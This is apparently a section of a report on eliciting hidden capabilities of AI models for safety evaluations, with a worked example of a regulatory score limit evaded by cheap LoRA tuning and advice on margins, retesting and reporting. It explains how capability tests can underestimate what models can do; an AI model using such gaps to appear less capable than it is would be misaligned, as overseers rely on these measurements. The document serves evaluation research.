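A high score after tuning may reflect an ability the model already had or one the tuning taught it. For open weights, the score counts towards C(B) in both cases. Anyone can repeat the tuning, so what matters is how much the tuning costs.

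Customers of a closed model can't tune it, so if tuning taught the model an ability, the tuned score overstates what they can do with it. If the model already had the ability, a prompt may bring it out, even if nobody has found the right one yet. Hofstätter and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

So far, only tuning has produced surface normals from Nano Banana Pro, and whether prompting could do so is unresolved. Prompts alone have worked on other image editors, so a cautious developer would assume that customers might eventually find one that works on this model. The tuned score isn't a firm upper limit for prompting, because putting solved examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning on some of the locked language models.

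The distinction also helps predict the resources needed to obtain an ability. According to *Bits That Count*, bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may therefore be able to reach a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more resources, in a more predictable amount. If controls suggest that a resource-intensive tuning run mostly revealed an existing ability, someone will probably find a way to reveal it with fewer resources.

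When a model acts on its own, the abilities it already has are a greater concern than those it would have to be taught, because it can use them without further training. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might also learn skills it lacks from material it reads while working.

### A pass mark of 60

Suppose a regulator lets a company release a generator's weights only if the model scores below 60 gIoU on ReasonSeg, which tests whether it can work out which object a phrase refers to. Being good at this task isn't dangerous, but Jadon and colleagues' scores for the 4B version of FLUX.2 Klein show how such a rule could fail.

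| Budget | Best score found | Below 60? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the original phrase | 18.5 | Yes |
| Prompt, with a language model to simplify the phrase | 24.2 | Yes |
| The same, plus LoRA (about 96 GPU-hours) | 63.3 | No |
| The same, with full tuning instead (roughly 1,170 GPU-hours) | 69.3 | No |
| Full tuning that includes training images from several benchmarks | 74.6 | No |

A tester who used only prompts would find the model more than 35 points below the limit and clear it. The LoRA run that takes it over the limit would cost less than $300 in computing, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The training data are public, though preparing them takes some skill.

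Testing each method separately wouldn't have revealed the problem. Adding the separate gains from simpler phrases and full tuning to the starting score gives a predicted score of 46.8, well below the limit. The actual score with both was 67.9, or 69.3 with the best language model.

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured score and the limit, in case better elicitation raises the score. Covering the difference between prompting and the best score in the table would take a margin of about 50 points, and only a model that scored below 10 would pass. If the test already includes LoRA, a margin of about 11 points would cover the remaining difference. Stronger elicitation therefore allows a smaller margin, so fewer harmless models fail.

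These margins are easy to calculate only because the later results exist. For a new model, testers would have to estimate the gap from similar models, and the actual gap could be larger. It could also be smaller, as with Nano Banana Pro, which scored 70.2 from a prompt and would have failed at the lowest budget.

### A plateau that looks like a limit

Testers may mistake the point where more data stops helping for an upper bound on a model's ability. When Du and colleagues doubled the training data for their surface-normal probe six times, its mean error fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 degrees. A tester could easily have concluded that the network's information about surfaces was accurate only to about 28 degrees.

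But LoRA reached an error of 20.3 degrees on the same network. At its rate of improvement, the probe would have needed about 54 more doublings of the data to match that. LoRA's error settled near 20 degrees, which may not be the network's limit either.

When scores level off, trying a different kind of method is a better test of what a model can do than applying more of the same one, even if the scores follow a smooth curve. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits a logistic curve to performance as the number of trained parameters grows, and finds that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closes 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning. The curve is useful for estimating how many parameters to train to reach a given score. But its upper limit is the score from full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether another method would do better.

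### What a capability report should contain

Readers can't tell from a single score how hard the testers tried. A more useful report would give the best score at each of several budgets, as in the ReasonSeg table, and state the labelled examples, computing power, staff time and access that each score required. Readers could then find the budget closest to that of the attacker they are worried about.

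Testers should use different kinds of elicitation methods and try promising ones together as well as separately. They should also report failures, since a failed prompt is more informative if readers can see what else the testers tried. The AI Security Institute already asks its researchers to report negative results.

Nine countries and the European Union published similar advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that testers record each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. It also recommends scoring every model's answers the same way, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each one's best performance. For image generators, testers would use the same readout for every model but could vary the prompts.

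Controls matter most when testing closed models. One such control is to apply the same tuning to a well-trained network that should lack the ability. A tester with a small budget could reasonably skip controls for an open-weight model and spend the money on stronger elicitation.

The report should also state the safety margin as a number and explain where it comes from. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins, but readers can't judge whether a margin is conservative without knowing its size. Readers also need evidence to judge claims about effort. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework only half marks for matching attackers' elicitation, because it stated an intention to do so without showing that the tests would be strong enough.

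According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers currently set safety buffers in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training progress. These units suit gradual improvement from one model to the next, but they work less well for a new elicitation method, which can raise the scores of many existing models at once without a new training run. Barnett and Thiergart add that a new method could bring out a dangerous ability and its expected warning signs at the same time, leaving no time to react.

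Developers therefore need to retest models as elicitation methods improve. Redwood Research argues that periodic retesting can work as long as the model stays on secure servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. After an open release, the developer can warn people about a bad result but can't recall the weights. The safety margin for an open release therefore has to cover elicitation improvements that nobody has made yet, so developers need to forecast those improvements as well as test the model.

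Outsiders can supply some of the new methods cheaply. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two hacking competitions to teams running AI systems and offered a total of $7,500 in prizes. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of one competition and the top 10% of the other. Prizes like these suit tasks that organisers can score automatically and share safely, so they don't suit most tests involving biological weapons.

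### Costs and remaining gaps

Testing ten tasks at four budgets with three methods each would take 120 experiments, before any repeats or controls. Developers can avoid much of this work by starting with the methods that need the least compute and moving to the others only if the model's score stays within the limit. A score is a lower bound on what the model can do, so one score over the limit is enough to fail it. In the FLUX.2 example, the LoRA result is already over the limit, so the full tuning run wouldn't change the decision.

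Better methods can also provide more evidence than additional test questions. Kaur calculates that one trial with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The probabilities are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a large benchmark can be a poor substitute for a skilled attempt.

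Publishing everything could help attackers, who could use the same recipe to bring out a dangerous ability. A developer could publish the scores, budgets and kinds of method, and give the exact prompts and training data only to a regulator or an outside tester. The public would have to trust someone else's check of the details, but that is better than having no information about budgets.

None of this helps with an ability that nobody thought to test. C(B) is defined for one task at a time, so a careful report on hacking contains no information about surface normals. In Bova and colleagues' terms, the detection rate for an untested ability is zero, and a margin on another task doesn't change that. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threats and abilities unknown to researchers among the limits of evaluation.

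Broad surveys with a few samples per task can reduce this gap. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks with twelve videos per task, and a developer could reserve part of its testing budget for similar exploration. Such a survey would have been worth doing for Nano Banana Pro, but one that relied on prompts might still have missed the model's ability to estimate surface normals. It would also miss any ability the testers didn't think to test.

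What a model can do at its best also differs from what it does reliably. An ability that works on 1% of tries may be enough for an attacker who can test code in private and discard the failures, but it is much less useful to someone who gets only one try.

A report should therefore give the success rate for a single try and for the number of tries the budget allows, and explain how the user would pick out a success. Both figures depend on elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that good elicitation still matters when measuring typical performance, since a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model look unreliable. A larger budget can also improve reliability, as it did for FLUX.2 when results from several colour legends were combined by voting.
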